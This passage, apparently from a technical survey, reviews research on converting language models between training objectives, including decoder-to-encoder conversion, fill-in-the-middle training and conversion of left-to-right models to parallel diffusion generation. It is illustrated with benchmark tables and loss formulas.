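Weller and colleagues tested conversion after much longer pretraining. Their Ettin models come in pairs of one encoder and one decoder, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained both models in a pair on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the attention mask and the objective. They trained most pairs on about 2 trillion tokens, but used only a third as many for the billion-parameter pair because they ran short of compute.

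Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the other objective for 50 billion tokens, about 2.5% of pretraining. The largest pair got a third as many tokens. They used their highest-quality data and a new learning-rate schedule with its own warmup and cooldown. The table gives scores after conversion for the two largest sizes. For MNLI and retrieval (finding passages that answer a search query), they fine-tuned every model on the task first.

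| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M encoder | 91.3 | 42.24 | 48.2 |
| 400M decoder | 88.2 | 39.93 | 53.1 |
| 400M decoder converted to encoder | 87.6 | 41.44 | 48.4 |
| 400M encoder converted to decoder | 89.4 | 39.69 | 49.1 |
| 1B encoder | 91.8 | 43.35 | 50.7 |
| 1B decoder | 89.9 | 41.70 | 59.0 |
| 1B decoder converted to encoder | 89.0 | 43.24 | 52.5 |
| 1B encoder converted to decoder | 90.5 | 40.77 | 52.2 |

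The headline result is that the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the converted billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, 91.3 to 89.0. The decoder was larger but trained on a third as much data, so the two used similar amounts of compute, roughly 4.8 × 10²¹ operations for the encoder and 4.1 × 10²¹ for the decoder. The billion-parameter encoder scored 91.8, so the converted model was also clearly behind an encoder of its own size.

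On MNLI, conversion slightly lowered the scores of both larger decoders. In retrieval, however, it closed about two-thirds of the gap at 400 million parameters and over 90% at a billion, so Weller and colleagues' general verdict that conversion is "subpar" is rather harsh for search.

Turning encoders into text generators worked badly, especially in larger models. At 68 million parameters the converted encoder matched the native decoder, but at a billion it trailed by almost seven points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 18.9 against the native decoder's 32.0. Converting the billion-parameter decoder into an encoder also lowered its score on generative tasks by 6.5 points.

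At these two sizes, MNLI scores followed the objective each model started with. An encoder converted to a decoder still beat the native decoder, which in turn beat a decoder converted to an encoder. Training on the new objective for 50 billion tokens was evidently not enough to erase the effects of two trillion tokens of pretraining.

### Causal training followed by masked training

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed amount of training between causal and masked training. They trained models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. To split a run, they took a causal model before its cooldown and finished the run with masked training. The table compares different splits of 42,000 steps for the 610-million-parameter model, with 40% of tokens hidden in the masked phase.

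| Causal steps + masked steps | MNLI | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 42,000 | 82.6 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 + 32,000 | 83.8 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000 + 21,000 | 83.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000 + 10,000 | 81.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000 + 0 | 75.5 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending about a quarter of the run on causal training gave the best score in every column. The gain on MNLI was 1.2 points, well outside the variation between fine-tuning runs. The question-answering averages are much noisier because one of the three datasets gave very unstable results. Hiding 20% of tokens instead of 40% made the masked-only baseline stronger on MNLI (83.1) and question answering (65.0), though it scored only 77.0 on retrieval. The mixed run still beat this baseline, but by less on the tasks where its lead had been largest.

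The benefit probably arises because causal training improves the model faster at first. After 5,000 steps, the causal model scored 66.8 on MNLI and the masked one 56.9. By 10,000 steps, the masked model led 73.4 to 69.8, and the causal model improved only slowly after that. Switching from causal to masked training early in the run combines the fast start with the higher eventual score.

The runs also show that comparing causal models before conversion can mislead a developer choosing a model size. With causal pretraining alone, MNLI scores were 74.6, 75.5 and 71.9 in order of increasing size, which would have given no reason to use the largest model, with a billion parameters. With masked pretraining, scores rose steadily with size, from 78.7 to 82.6 to 84.4.

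In a separate experiment, closer to Ettin's, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues started with 610-million-parameter models that had already gone through a cooldown. They gave both the causal model and the masked model the same amount of additional masked training.

| Extra masked steps | Share of pretraining | MNLI: causal base / masked base | Question answering: causal base / masked base |
|---|---|---|---|
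| None | 0% | 75.5 / 82.6 | 42.1 / 62.8 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 78.2 / 82.9 | 47.9 / 63.6 |
| 12,000 | 29% | 83.1 / 83.2 | 63.2 / 66.6 |
| 22,000 | 52% | 84.0 / 83.3 | 66.6 / 67.7 |

With the longest conversion, the causal base overtook the masked one on MNLI but stayed slightly behind on question answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that converting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder. They didn't measure how much of their ability to generate text the converted models lost.

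### How both results can hold

The two conversions used almost the same number of tokens, since 22,000 steps come to about 52 billion. But that was half the length of pretraining for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, and one-fortieth for Weller and colleagues. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped their conversion at 5%, the result was much like Ettin's, with the converted model more than four points behind an encoder given no extra training.

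Comparing the two studies suggests that a conversion has to be long relative to the pretraining it follows, but neither tested this. One could test it directly by giving the same 50 billion tokens of masked training to copies of one decoder saved after, say, 100 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Ettin's scores alone don't show that a longer conversion would have succeeded, because its larger decoders hadn't begun to improve on MNLI.

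The two studies also use different baselines. Weller and colleagues compare a briefly converted decoder with an encoder pretrained entirely on the masked objective, which tests whether a short conversion can replace using that objective throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compare ways of using the same amount of training, whether total or additional. A decoder can perform worse than a long-trained encoder and still be a good starting point for someone who has no such encoder.

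Weller and colleagues' own explanation is that causal training has an advantage only in small runs, because it learns from every token. The shorter runs in the other study partly support this. Starting with causal training for a quarter of the run improved retrieval by 5.0 points in a 12,000-step run but by only 0.3 in a 42,000-step run. On MNLI, though, the advantage stayed at about 1.2 points. The advantage may disappear somewhere between 100 billion and 2 trillion tokens, but nobody has tested this.

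Smaller differences could also matter. Weller and colleagues hid 15% of tokens during conversion instead of 40%, and had the model predict each hidden token from the vector just before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps. That may have been too few for the causal models to adjust to two-way attention, which would have exaggerated their initial deficit.

A developer's best choice depends largely on which models already exist. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares encoders and decoders trained from scratch on 10 or 20 billion tokens, and finds that encoders produce better sentence vectors for search and similar tasks. Converted decoders that had already trained on about 10 trillion tokens did better than either overall, although an encoder trained on just 10 billion tokens beat one of these converted decoders on Japanese retrieval.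 More pretraining did not always help, since a decoder pretrained on about 100 billion tokens converted about as well as one pretrained on 18 trillion. Weller and colleagues also expect converted decoders to remain the best option at large sizes, where hardly any encoders exist, even though they believe a 3-billion-parameter encoder would probably beat the converted 7-billion-parameter models that lead the rankings.

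### A temporary switch to causal training

Causal training can also help a model that starts and ends as an encoder. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted existing French and English encoders to medical text. They added a causal mask to the encoder and trained it on next-token prediction, then removed the causal mask and returned to masked language modeling for 10% as many tokens. A baseline used masked language modeling throughout, with the same data, schedule and compute.

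For a 150-million-parameter French encoder, the detour consisted of 10 billion causal tokens and 1 billion masked ones. It raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6, with gains on all eight. A larger French model improved from 63.0 to 64.2. In English the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, and scores on some tasks fell. Touchent and de la Clergerie think this is because the English base model had probably already trained on medical text, so it had less left to learn.

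They then looked for the part of the network responsible. The detour changed the first eight of the French model's 22 layers at least five times as much as a different random seed did, while deeper layers changed about equally under either objective. The difference in the early layers survived the return to masked training. To find out whether it mattered, they repeated the detour with some layers frozen, so that training couldn't change them:

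- With the first eight layers frozen during the causal phase, the score fell from 61.6 to 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from the masked baseline.
- With the next seven frozen instead, it was 61.2.
- With the first eight frozen only during the return to masked training, it was also 61.2.

The early layers therefore had to change during the causal phase for the detour to work. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute this to the larger number of predictions in causal training, which computes a loss at every position, while their masked baseline computes one at 30% of positions. A test on long documents fits this explanation. They inserted a medical fact into a text and trained a simple classifier to detect it from the encoder's output. The classifier's accuracy was 62.2% after the detour and 51.6% for the baseline, compared with 50% for guessing.

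Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers only in the detour models, but freezing might have hurt the masked baseline just as much, since early layers may need to change whenever an encoder moves to a new subject, whatever the objective. They also copied the first eight layers from a detour model into a masked one, which slightly lowered the masked model's score on a diagnosis task. What the early layers learn from causal training seems to help only later layers that have trained alongside them.

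## Teaching a left-to-right model to fill in the middle

A decoder can keep its causal mask and still use the text after a gap if that text is moved earlier in the input. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) taught OpenAI models to fill gaps this way by rearranging some of their training documents. Models that trained on rearranged documents from the start learned the skill with no extra compute and no measurable loss of left-to-right ability. A model that had already finished pretraining needed additional training equal to half its pretraining to catch up. Recent code models appear to have learned to fill gaps usably with far less additional training, but it's unclear whether they do it as well as they would have if they had learned from the start.

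### Moving the middle to the end

Suppose a training document consists of this short Python function:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = sum(prices)
    return round(result, 2)
```

A preprocessing program cuts it in two places and moves the middle part to the end.

| New order | Part | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefix | `def total(prices):` |
| 2 | Suffix | `return round(result, 2)` |
| 3 | Middle | `result = sum(prices)` |

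The program puts a special marker before each part and an end token after the middle. The model then trains on the rearranged text with ordinary next-token prediction. When it predicts the middle, it has already processed the return line, which shows that the missing line must define `result`. From the prefix alone, it could only guess the variable's name. Once the model is trained, a code editor can send it the text before the cursor, the text after it and the marker for the middle. The model then generates text until it produces the end token.

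U-PaLM's gap-filling also moved missing words to the end, but Bavarian and colleagues kept the causal mask and computed the loss on all three parts, not just the missing one. A rearranged document therefore provides about as many predictions to train on as an ordinary one. Bavarian and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that computing the loss on all three parts was crucial for preserving left-to-right skill.

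They made the cuts at random characters, so a gap can start in the middle of a word, as it often does when a programmer is typing. To test this, they removed random stretches of code from working functions and counted how often the completed function passed its unit tests. A 411-million-parameter model trained on random cuts passed 32.1% of the time. Models of the same size passed 10.2% of the time when trained only on cuts between tokens, and 1.5% when trained only on cuts between lines.

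How well a model fills in the middle also depends on the order of the prefix and suffix. Putting the suffix first worked slightly better, probably because the middle then comes right after the prefix. But a model trained only on this order filled 58.6% of single-line gaps when the suffix came first and 2.3% when the prefix came first. Bavarian and colleagues therefore trained their main models on both orders.

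### Infilling learned during pretraining

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For both code and ordinary prose, they trained each size twice, once with no documents rearranged and once with half of them rearranged. The models trained on rearranged documents reached the same left-to-right loss as the others, even though they had seen only half their documents in the original order. They also performed as well, within the margin of error, on standard tests of language and programming.

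A likely reason is that cutting up a document effectively turns it into three shorter ones. The model still predicts each piece from left to right, so it gets nearly the same training as before.

Bavarian and colleagues trained 844-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, rearranging 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the documents, to find out when rearranging does harm. Left-to-right loss was unaffected up to 90% but clearly worse at 100%. The model trained at 100% was still about as good as the others at writing a function from its description.

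They call this result "FIM-for-free" (FIM stands for fill-in-the-middle), but acknowledge that tests they didn't run might reveal a downside. *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens*, a 2024 paper on infilling within words, cites later work that found a slight drop in performance on downstream tasks.

The two kinds of model can also differ in ways that test scores don't show. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, one of them with rearranged documents. The models scored almost identically on eight standard tests but memorised repeated book passages differently. Given the 100 tokens before a passage, the left-to-right model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 32 tokens in 3,279 cases, compared with 2,230 for the infilling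 model. However, the infilling model memorised more of the passages that were repeated 128 times in training.

### Infilling learned after pretraining

Bavarian and colleagues tested whether a finished model could learn infilling quickly, using a 1.4-billion-parameter code model that had trained on 100 billion tokens without any rearranged documents. They fine-tuned it in 16 ways, combining two training lengths, two shares of rearranged documents and four learning rates (10, 20, 50 or 100% of the rate used in pretraining). The goal was to match the infilling performance of a native model, which had trained on 100 billion tokens with half the documents rearranged and had no fine-tuning.

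| Fine-tuning tokens | Share rearranged | Rearranged tokens, approximately | Learning rates that matched the native model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 50% | 12.5 billion | None |
| 25 billion | 90% | 22.5 billion | None |
| 50 billion | 50% | 25 billion | None |
| 50 billion | 90% | 45 billion | Only the full pretraining rate |

Only the most aggressive setting caught up with the native model, and it required extra compute equal to 50% of that used in pretraining. A better native model was also possible. In pretraining experiments with the 844-million-parameter model, raising the share of rearranged documents from 50% to 90% increased the pass rate on random gaps from 37.9% to 42.0%.

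The late model needed about 45 billion tokens of rearranged text, close to the roughly 50 billion the native model had processed. For the native model, this text replaced ordinary text with no downside, while the late model had to process it on top of a full pretraining run. But the late model could already write code, so it should have needed less rearranged text than a model learning everything at once. The amount of text also can't be the whole explanation, since the same 45 billion tokens weren't enough at half the learning rate.

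Fine-tuning at first sharply reduced the model's ability to write functions from descriptions, especially at high learning rates, but the ability recovered to about its former level by the end.

A developer who doesn't need to match a model trained to infill from the start can stop fine-tuning much earlier. Bavarian and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning was enough for non-trivial infilling, particularly with a high learning rate and a large share of rearranged documents.

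### Whether attention patterns harden

Bavarian and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining may fix the model's attention patterns so firmly that they take a long time to change, which they call "ossification". Within each piece of a rearranged document, the prediction task is the same as before. But when the model writes the middle, it must draw on the prefix for what came before in the original document and on the suffix for what comes next. A model trained only on ordinary text has never had to do this.

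The explanation is plausible and consistent with the need for a high learning rate, but the fine-tuning results don't test it directly. The model also had to learn new markers and when to stop writing, and either could have slowed its learning. A low learning rate would slow the learning of any new skill, whether or not the model's attention patterns had become hard to change.

A better test would be to save checkpoints after, say, 10, 30 and 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, then give each the same infilling training at the same learning rate. If attention patterns become harder to change during pretraining, the later checkpoints should learn infilling more slowly, despite being better at code. Researchers could also measure how much attention the model pays to the suffix during fine-tuning. If this rises quickly while the pass rate stays low, something other than attention to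 the suffix is limiting performance. They could also freeze the attention weights in one copy and the remaining weights in another, much as Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers of their medical encoders.

The 3-billion-parameter models provide some indirect evidence. When predicting a passage from ordinary preceding text, the infilling model placed 64.6% of its attention on that text, compared with 60.4% for the left-to-right model. The rest went to the part of the passage already processed. Infilling training therefore changes attention even when there is no gap to fill. But the difference is modest, and von Arx and Dieudonné trained both models from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show that the left-to-right pattern would be hard to change later.

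### Small differences in loss, large differences in infilling

Bavarian and colleagues also warn against judging infilling by loss. Their models processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split long documents into chunks. Rearranging a document before splitting it could put the prefix or suffix in a different chunk from the middle. Rearranging after splitting avoided this and clearly improved pass rates at every model size, but it lowered the loss on rearranged text by only about 0.001 nats per token.

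Early experiments that measured loss suggested that rearranging 90% of documents instead of 50% would bring a negligible benefit, so the main models used 50%. But training the 6.9-billion-parameter model again with 90% later raised its pass rate on multi-line gaps from 40.6% to 44.1%.

Averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose two models give identical probabilities to every token in a 1,000-token text except the end token, which one gives a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.82. Their average losses differ by

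ln(0.82 / 0.30) / 1,000 ≈ 0.001 nats per token.

But the second model stops in the right place 82% of the time, compared with only 30% for the first. Infilling models often keep writing past the point where the middle should join the suffix, and cutting off the excess usually doesn't repair the join. A developer choosing between infilling methods needs to test the completed code, whatever pretraining loss indicates about a model's general ability.

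### How recent code models learn infilling

Many developers now include infilling in pretraining, as Bavarian and colleagues recommended. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model trained with a rearrangement rate of 50% in its main pretraining phase and 10% in a later one. Others include infilling in later stages of training. According to *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), Mify-Coder's developers compared rates of 15% and 30% during continued pretraining and settled on 25%. The four scores they compared measure code writing and the prediction of program behaviour, so they don't show which rate is best for infilling. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team included infilling in the second stage of training, but that stage used trillions of tokens, so it was not a brief conversion.

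The best evidence that models can learn infilling late with less data comes from the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then introduced infilling in a further stage of 100 billion. A tenth of that stage was code, and half of the code documents were rearranged, which gives roughly 5 billion rearranged tokens. That is equivalent to less than 0.1% of the pretraining data, compared with 45% in the one successful run by Bavarian and colleagues.

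In trials of different data mixes for this stage, the final mix gave an infilling score of 31.7, while a mix without code, mathematics or worked reasoning gave 0.1. The model evidently learned infilling in this late stage, although the final mix also contained a lot of other code. A mix with more code, mathematics and worked reasoning raised the score to 37.7 but lowered scores on general question answering.

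These results are some evidence against a strong version of the hardening hypothesis. Olmo 3 had almost 60 times as much ordinary training as OpenAI's model before it was first trained to fill gaps, yet a few billion tokens were still enough for it to reach a usable level. But the Olmo 3 models are larger, and a score of 31.7 doesn't show how well a native version would have done. Bavarian and colleagues had also found that matching a native model takes much more fine-tuning than reaching a usable level.

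An even shorter conversion can teach a model a new format for infilling. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models copy out the lines around a gap and then write a replacement for them, which also lets the models correct mistakes in the surrounding code. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model on about 80,000 examples, 20,000 of them in this format. The fine-tuned model did better than the base model's ordinary infilling on four of five benchmarks and slightly worse on the fifth. But the base model had already learned infilling in pretraining, so this doesn't show that 20,000 examples could teach the skill from scratch.

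The same experiments show that later training can easily hide the skill. On one benchmark, the Qwen base model filled 57.1% of gaps exactly right, while the chat version filled 23.4% when asked in plain language. The chat version reached 44.4% with the search-and-replace format and no further training, so much of the skill had survived chat training.

Infilling can also prepare a model for other tasks. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed whole functions from Python files and trained models to write out their reasoning and then the missing code. The models already knew how to fill gaps, and the aim was to make them better coding agents. This stage used 2.6 billion tokens and came before the usual agent training. It raised the share of real software issues that a 14-billion-parameter model could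 fix from 26.2% to 29.2%. It also protected the model's general coding ability. Agent training alone reduced the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 37.2 to 24.1, but with the infilling stage first, the final score was 35.2. The infilling stage made models worse at following instructions, so the researchers compared them only after agent training.

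## From word-by-word generation to parallel generation by diffusion

A model trained for infilling can use the text on both sides of a gap, but it still writes one token at a time. A diffusion language model fills in many tokens on each pass through the network, which can make it much faster for a single user. Developers commonly make one by converting a left-to-right model, because training from scratch takes much more compute. The largest conversions write two to four times as fast as ordinary models and keep most of the original model's abilities, usually with some loss of quality. It is less clear how much of the change comes from the new objective, because these projects also used new training data and didn't train the original model on the same data for comparison.

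### Filling many blanks at once

For each text, the training program draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a placeholder with probability t. The model then predicts all the hidden tokens. The old and new losses are

next-token loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

masked diffusion loss = −(1/t) Σᵢ∈M log p(xᵢ | the tokens outside M),

where M is the set of hidden positions. Encoders train on the same sum, but usually with a fixed share of tokens hidden. Varying t gives the model practice with texts that are nearly complete and texts that are nearly empty. The factor 1/t balances them. A 1,000-token text has about 100 hidden tokens at t = 0.1 and about 500 at t = 0.5, and with weights of 10 and 2, both have a total weight of 1,000. Averaged over t, the new loss is only an upper bound on the text's log loss, so researchers mostly compare the two kinds of model by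 test scores.

To generate text, the model starts from a block of placeholders and predicts every token in it. The sampling program keeps the most confident predictions, turns the rest back into placeholders, and runs the model again with the kept tokens as context. A left-to-right model needs 128 passes to write 128 tokens, while a diffusion model can use 64 or 16.

Using fewer passes lowers quality, because the model chooses the tokens in each pass independently of each other. *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at Any-Order Generation* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) describes this as a shallow dependency structure, in which each new token depends only on those already visible. Suppose "She flew to ___ ___" should end with "Hong Kong" or "Las Vegas", with equal probability. A model that fills both blanks in one pass will write "Hong Vegas" or "Las Kong" half the time. With two passes,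 it can choose the second word to match the first.

### Adapting a left-to-right model

As in the encoder conversions, the developer has to remove the causal mask. The targets would normally also move by one position. In "I really like chocolate", a next-token model predicts "like" at the position of "really", while a masked diffusion model would naturally predict it at the placeholder for "like". Many conversions still take the prediction for each hidden token from the position before it, so that the output layer can keep doing what it learned in pretraining. The order of generation is also no longer fixed, so the model has to make good predictions from any combination of visible tokens.

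DiffuLLaMA (2024) established this approach by converting a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It gradually relaxed the causal mask and kept the one-position shift. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) reports that this conversion used 65 billion tokens. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch, used 2.3 trillion, about 35 times as many.

The same project converted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into DiffuGPT. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both models with SEDD, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. The table gives the accuracy of the larger versions and the score expected from guessing.

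| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 38.3 | 50.7 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| DiffuGPT, 355M | 37.2 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 59.6 |
| SEDD, 424M | 31.5 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 56.1 |

DiffuGPT beat SEDD on all four tests, although it had the benefit of GPT-2's pretraining. The comparison with GPT-2 is less favourable than it looks, because DiffuGPT's gains are on tests where GPT-2 was only slightly better than guessing. GPT-2 did best on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and converting the model to diffusion removed almost half of its lead over guessing there.

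These early conversions didn't clearly make generation faster. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2025 method called D2F with producing the first diffusion language models to generate text faster than left-to-right models of the same size.

### Widening the blocks gradually

LLaDA2.0 scaled up conversion to diffusion to 100 billion parameters. Despite the name, it started from Ant Group's left-to-right Ling models rather than from LLaDA. Bie and colleagues found that switching objectives abruptly often made training unstable and damaged the knowledge gained in pretraining, so they changed the objective in stages.

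Their method uses block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks of text from left to right and fills in each block by diffusion. With a block size of one token, this is ordinary left-to-right generation. The researchers increased the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, the whole length of a training sequence. They did most of the training at this size, where each step needs less compute because the network doesn't have to process a clean copy of the text alongside the one with hidden tokens. They then reduced the block size in steps to about 32, because a model with small blocks can store its work on finished blocks and reuse it. They call this schedule "warmup-stable-decay", which here describes the block size, not the learning rate.

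The placeholder was one source of instability. It had never appeared in the original training data, and its internal vector had shrunk to almost zero. Adding random noise to this vector early in the conversion kept the gradients from exploding.

After the conversion, the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, then trained them on 1.5 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On 47 benchmarks, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for the original Ling model. The 16-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3, slightly below the 65.8 of its original. The results varied widely by subject. The larger model's score rose from 86.0 to 94.5 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, but fell from 67.1 to 62.0 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and from 23.7 to 4.3 on a test of advanced applied mathematics.

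The larger model produced 535 tokens per second, about twice as many as either of two left-to-right models of similar scale. Some of this speed came from another change to the training objective. The sampling program accepts a token outright only if its probability exceeds 95%, so Bie and colleagues added a loss that raises the probability of tokens the model already predicts correctly. Without this loss, the model produced 383 tokens per second.

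The paper doesn't report how many tokens the conversion took. The researchers dropped one data-saving technique because it helped only with fewer than 100 billion tokens, which suggests that they used more than that. They also didn't train a diffusion model of this size from scratch.

Du and colleagues also increase the number of tokens the model predicts together, but only to four. They then choose each group of tokens from random positions in the text. Each group still depends on all earlier groups, so the model keeps more of the step-by-step structure of left-to-right generation. They report better results than diffusion models on question answering, commonsense reasoning and story infilling, with much less training data.

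### Random words instead of placeholders

A placeholder shows the model which tokens are missing. Another form of diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so the model has to work out which are wrong. The model can therefore revise any token throughout generation, and a later pass can change "Hong Vegas" to "Hong Kong".

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind used this method to convert a 25-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, using less than 10% of the original model's training tokens. DiffusionGemma starts each block of 256 tokens as random tokens and revises it in about 12 passes, finishing an average of 20 tokens per pass. It writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A small model can also speed up a large left-to-right model by drafting several tokens for it to check, but the best such methods produce three to six tokens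 per pass, according to the report.

DiffusionGemma kept Gemma 4's ability to handle images, long texts and step-by-step reasoning. It can still write from left to right, with slightly worse results. But in Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) acknowledge that its overall quality is below Gemma 4's, and recommend the original where quality matters most. They report that DiffusionGemma is up to four times faster on a dedicated GPU. The speed advantage shrinks when a cloud server handles many users at once, because the server can already keep its processors busy by processing requests together, and DiffusionGemma may then cost more to run.

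According to the technical report, starting from Gemma 4 sacrificed some quality to save a lot of compute. This implies that a diffusion model trained from scratch would be better, but Google didn't train one for comparison.

### Whether the route matters

Most earlier conversions used placeholders, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether a developer who wants the random-word version should make a masked diffusion model first. They converted a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 directly to each kind of diffusion, and also to each kind by way of the other, using the same amount of data for every route. They scored the generated text by its perplexity under another language model, where lower perplexity means more predictable text.

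Training directly on random-word diffusion worked about as well as training on masked diffusion first, so the masked stage was unnecessary. A model that trained in the opposite order, on random words before masked diffusion, got no lower than 116.3, substantially worse than the other routes. A possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that random-word training teaches a model to treat the words it is given as possibly wrong, whereas in masked diffusion every visible word is correct.

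The evidence comes from one small model and one imperfect measure, perplexity. Repetitive text can get a very good perplexity, and one masked model in the same study scored 60.0 while producing fragments of repeated numbers. Small training choices also affected the results. The researchers proved that four published diffusion losses amount to the same objective, yet the best perplexity from converting a model with each loss ranged from 100.7 to 124.7, because the methods weight examples differently and use different batch sizes.

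### Keeping the old model's internal representations

In *Don't Retrain—Align*, Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a left-to-right model already represents language well and only needs to learn a new way of generating it. They therefore add a second term to the loss that discourages the model's internal vectors from changing.

Their method uses two copies of a Qwen3 model. One stays frozen, keeps its causal mask and processes the complete text. The other has no causal mask, processes the text with hidden tokens, and learns to fill them in. The total loss is

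masked diffusion loss + 10 × (1 − similarity),

where similarity is the average cosine similarity between the two copies' vectors, layer by layer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Both this method and the baseline also included a small extra loss from earlier work.

After 200,000 steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.5% of HumanEval problems in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 31.1% without the similarity term. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 31.0% and 24.9%. Early in training, the aligned model also outperformed a diffusion model trained from scratch. A weight of 10 gave better results than weaker or stronger alignment. The comparison with and without the similarity term is good evidence that it helps, because both runs used the same data and number of steps. However, running the frozen copy adds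 roughly a third to the compute for each step.

Peng and colleagues also report that training on 0.8 billion tokens of unique text worked better than training on 50 billion. Both runs processed up to 79 billion tokens, so the model went through the smaller dataset about 100 times.

Their comparison with other diffusion models depends heavily on allowing ten attempts. With ten attempts per problem, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of HumanEval, slightly more than the 59.2% for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that took 580 billion tokens to convert. With one attempt, it solved only 30.5%, against 56.7% for Dream. The tests also used 128 passes to write 128 tokens, so they don't show a gain in speed.

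### A conversion in four hours

Kuiper and Bagheri went furthest in reducing the compute. They froze all the original weights and trained only small additions to them, a technique called LoRA. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two narrower matrices. They modified only two of the matrices that control attention in each layer, and the additions made up 4–6% of the final parameters. They also dropped the one-position shift, so the model predicts each hidden token at its own position.

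They used the same recipe on four models that had already learned to follow instructions. Each conversion took at most 102.4 million tokens and three to four hours on a single GPU. Converting Llama cost about $11. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy before and after conversion, with LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, for comparison.

| Model | Average of nine tests | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval |
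|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.7 → 50.6 | 64.8 → 68.8 | 87.2 → 64.0 | 74.0 → 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 → 48.7 | 53.6 → 59.2 | 86.4 → 65.6 | 56.0 → 31.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 64.4 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 57.6 | 87.2 → 65.6 | 94.0 → 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 → 49.0 | 65.6 → 56.8 | 92.0 → 60.8 | 89.0 → 29.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.9 | 56.0 | 64.8 | 40.0 |

The best converted model came within 1.3 points of LLaDA on average, despite so little training. But multiple-choice questions require only a single letter, and scores fell sharply when the model had to write out a calculation or a program. Doubling the training of the Llama version raised its average by only half a point.

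The converted models also produced less fluent text. When they generated 128 tokens in 64 passes, their text had a perplexity of 8.3 to 11.1, as scored by another model, compared with 4.1 for LLaDA and 2.2 to 3.0 for the original models. Using more passes generally helped, but that gives up the advantage of parallel generation. Kuiper and Bagheri didn't measure actual speed, and they point out that each diffusion pass has to process the whole answer.

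### New objective or new data

None of these experiments included a control in which the original model continued training on next-token prediction with the same additional data. BigScience's researchers ran one when they switched a decoder to gap-filling, and found that extra training alone didn't account for the gain.

Improvements after a conversion are hard to interpret when the training data could also explain them. LLaDA2.0's instruction training included a lot of mathematics and code, which could explain its higher programming scores. BYOD's training data included practice questions from MMLU, which may be why three of the four models improved on that test.

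Some of the losses are easier to attribute to diffusion. When Kuiper and Bagheri checked the programs that the longer-trained Llama conversion wrote for HumanEval, 28% had syntax errors that prevented the code from being parsed. The original Llama made no such errors. One would expect mismatched pieces of code from a model that fills in several tokens without coordinating them, although unfamiliar training data could also have contributed.

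### Training for the way the model is run

Even the diffusion loss doesn't quite match how people use the model. In *Train the Sampler You Run*, Najafgholizadeh (2026) considers a model that fills a block in a few passes and chooses at random which tokens to fill on each pass. The same sentence can then arise through many different plans, and what matters is its total probability across all of them. Standard training instead tries to make the sentence probable under every plan separately:

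standard loss = average over plans of (−log probability)

new loss = −log (average over plans of the probability).

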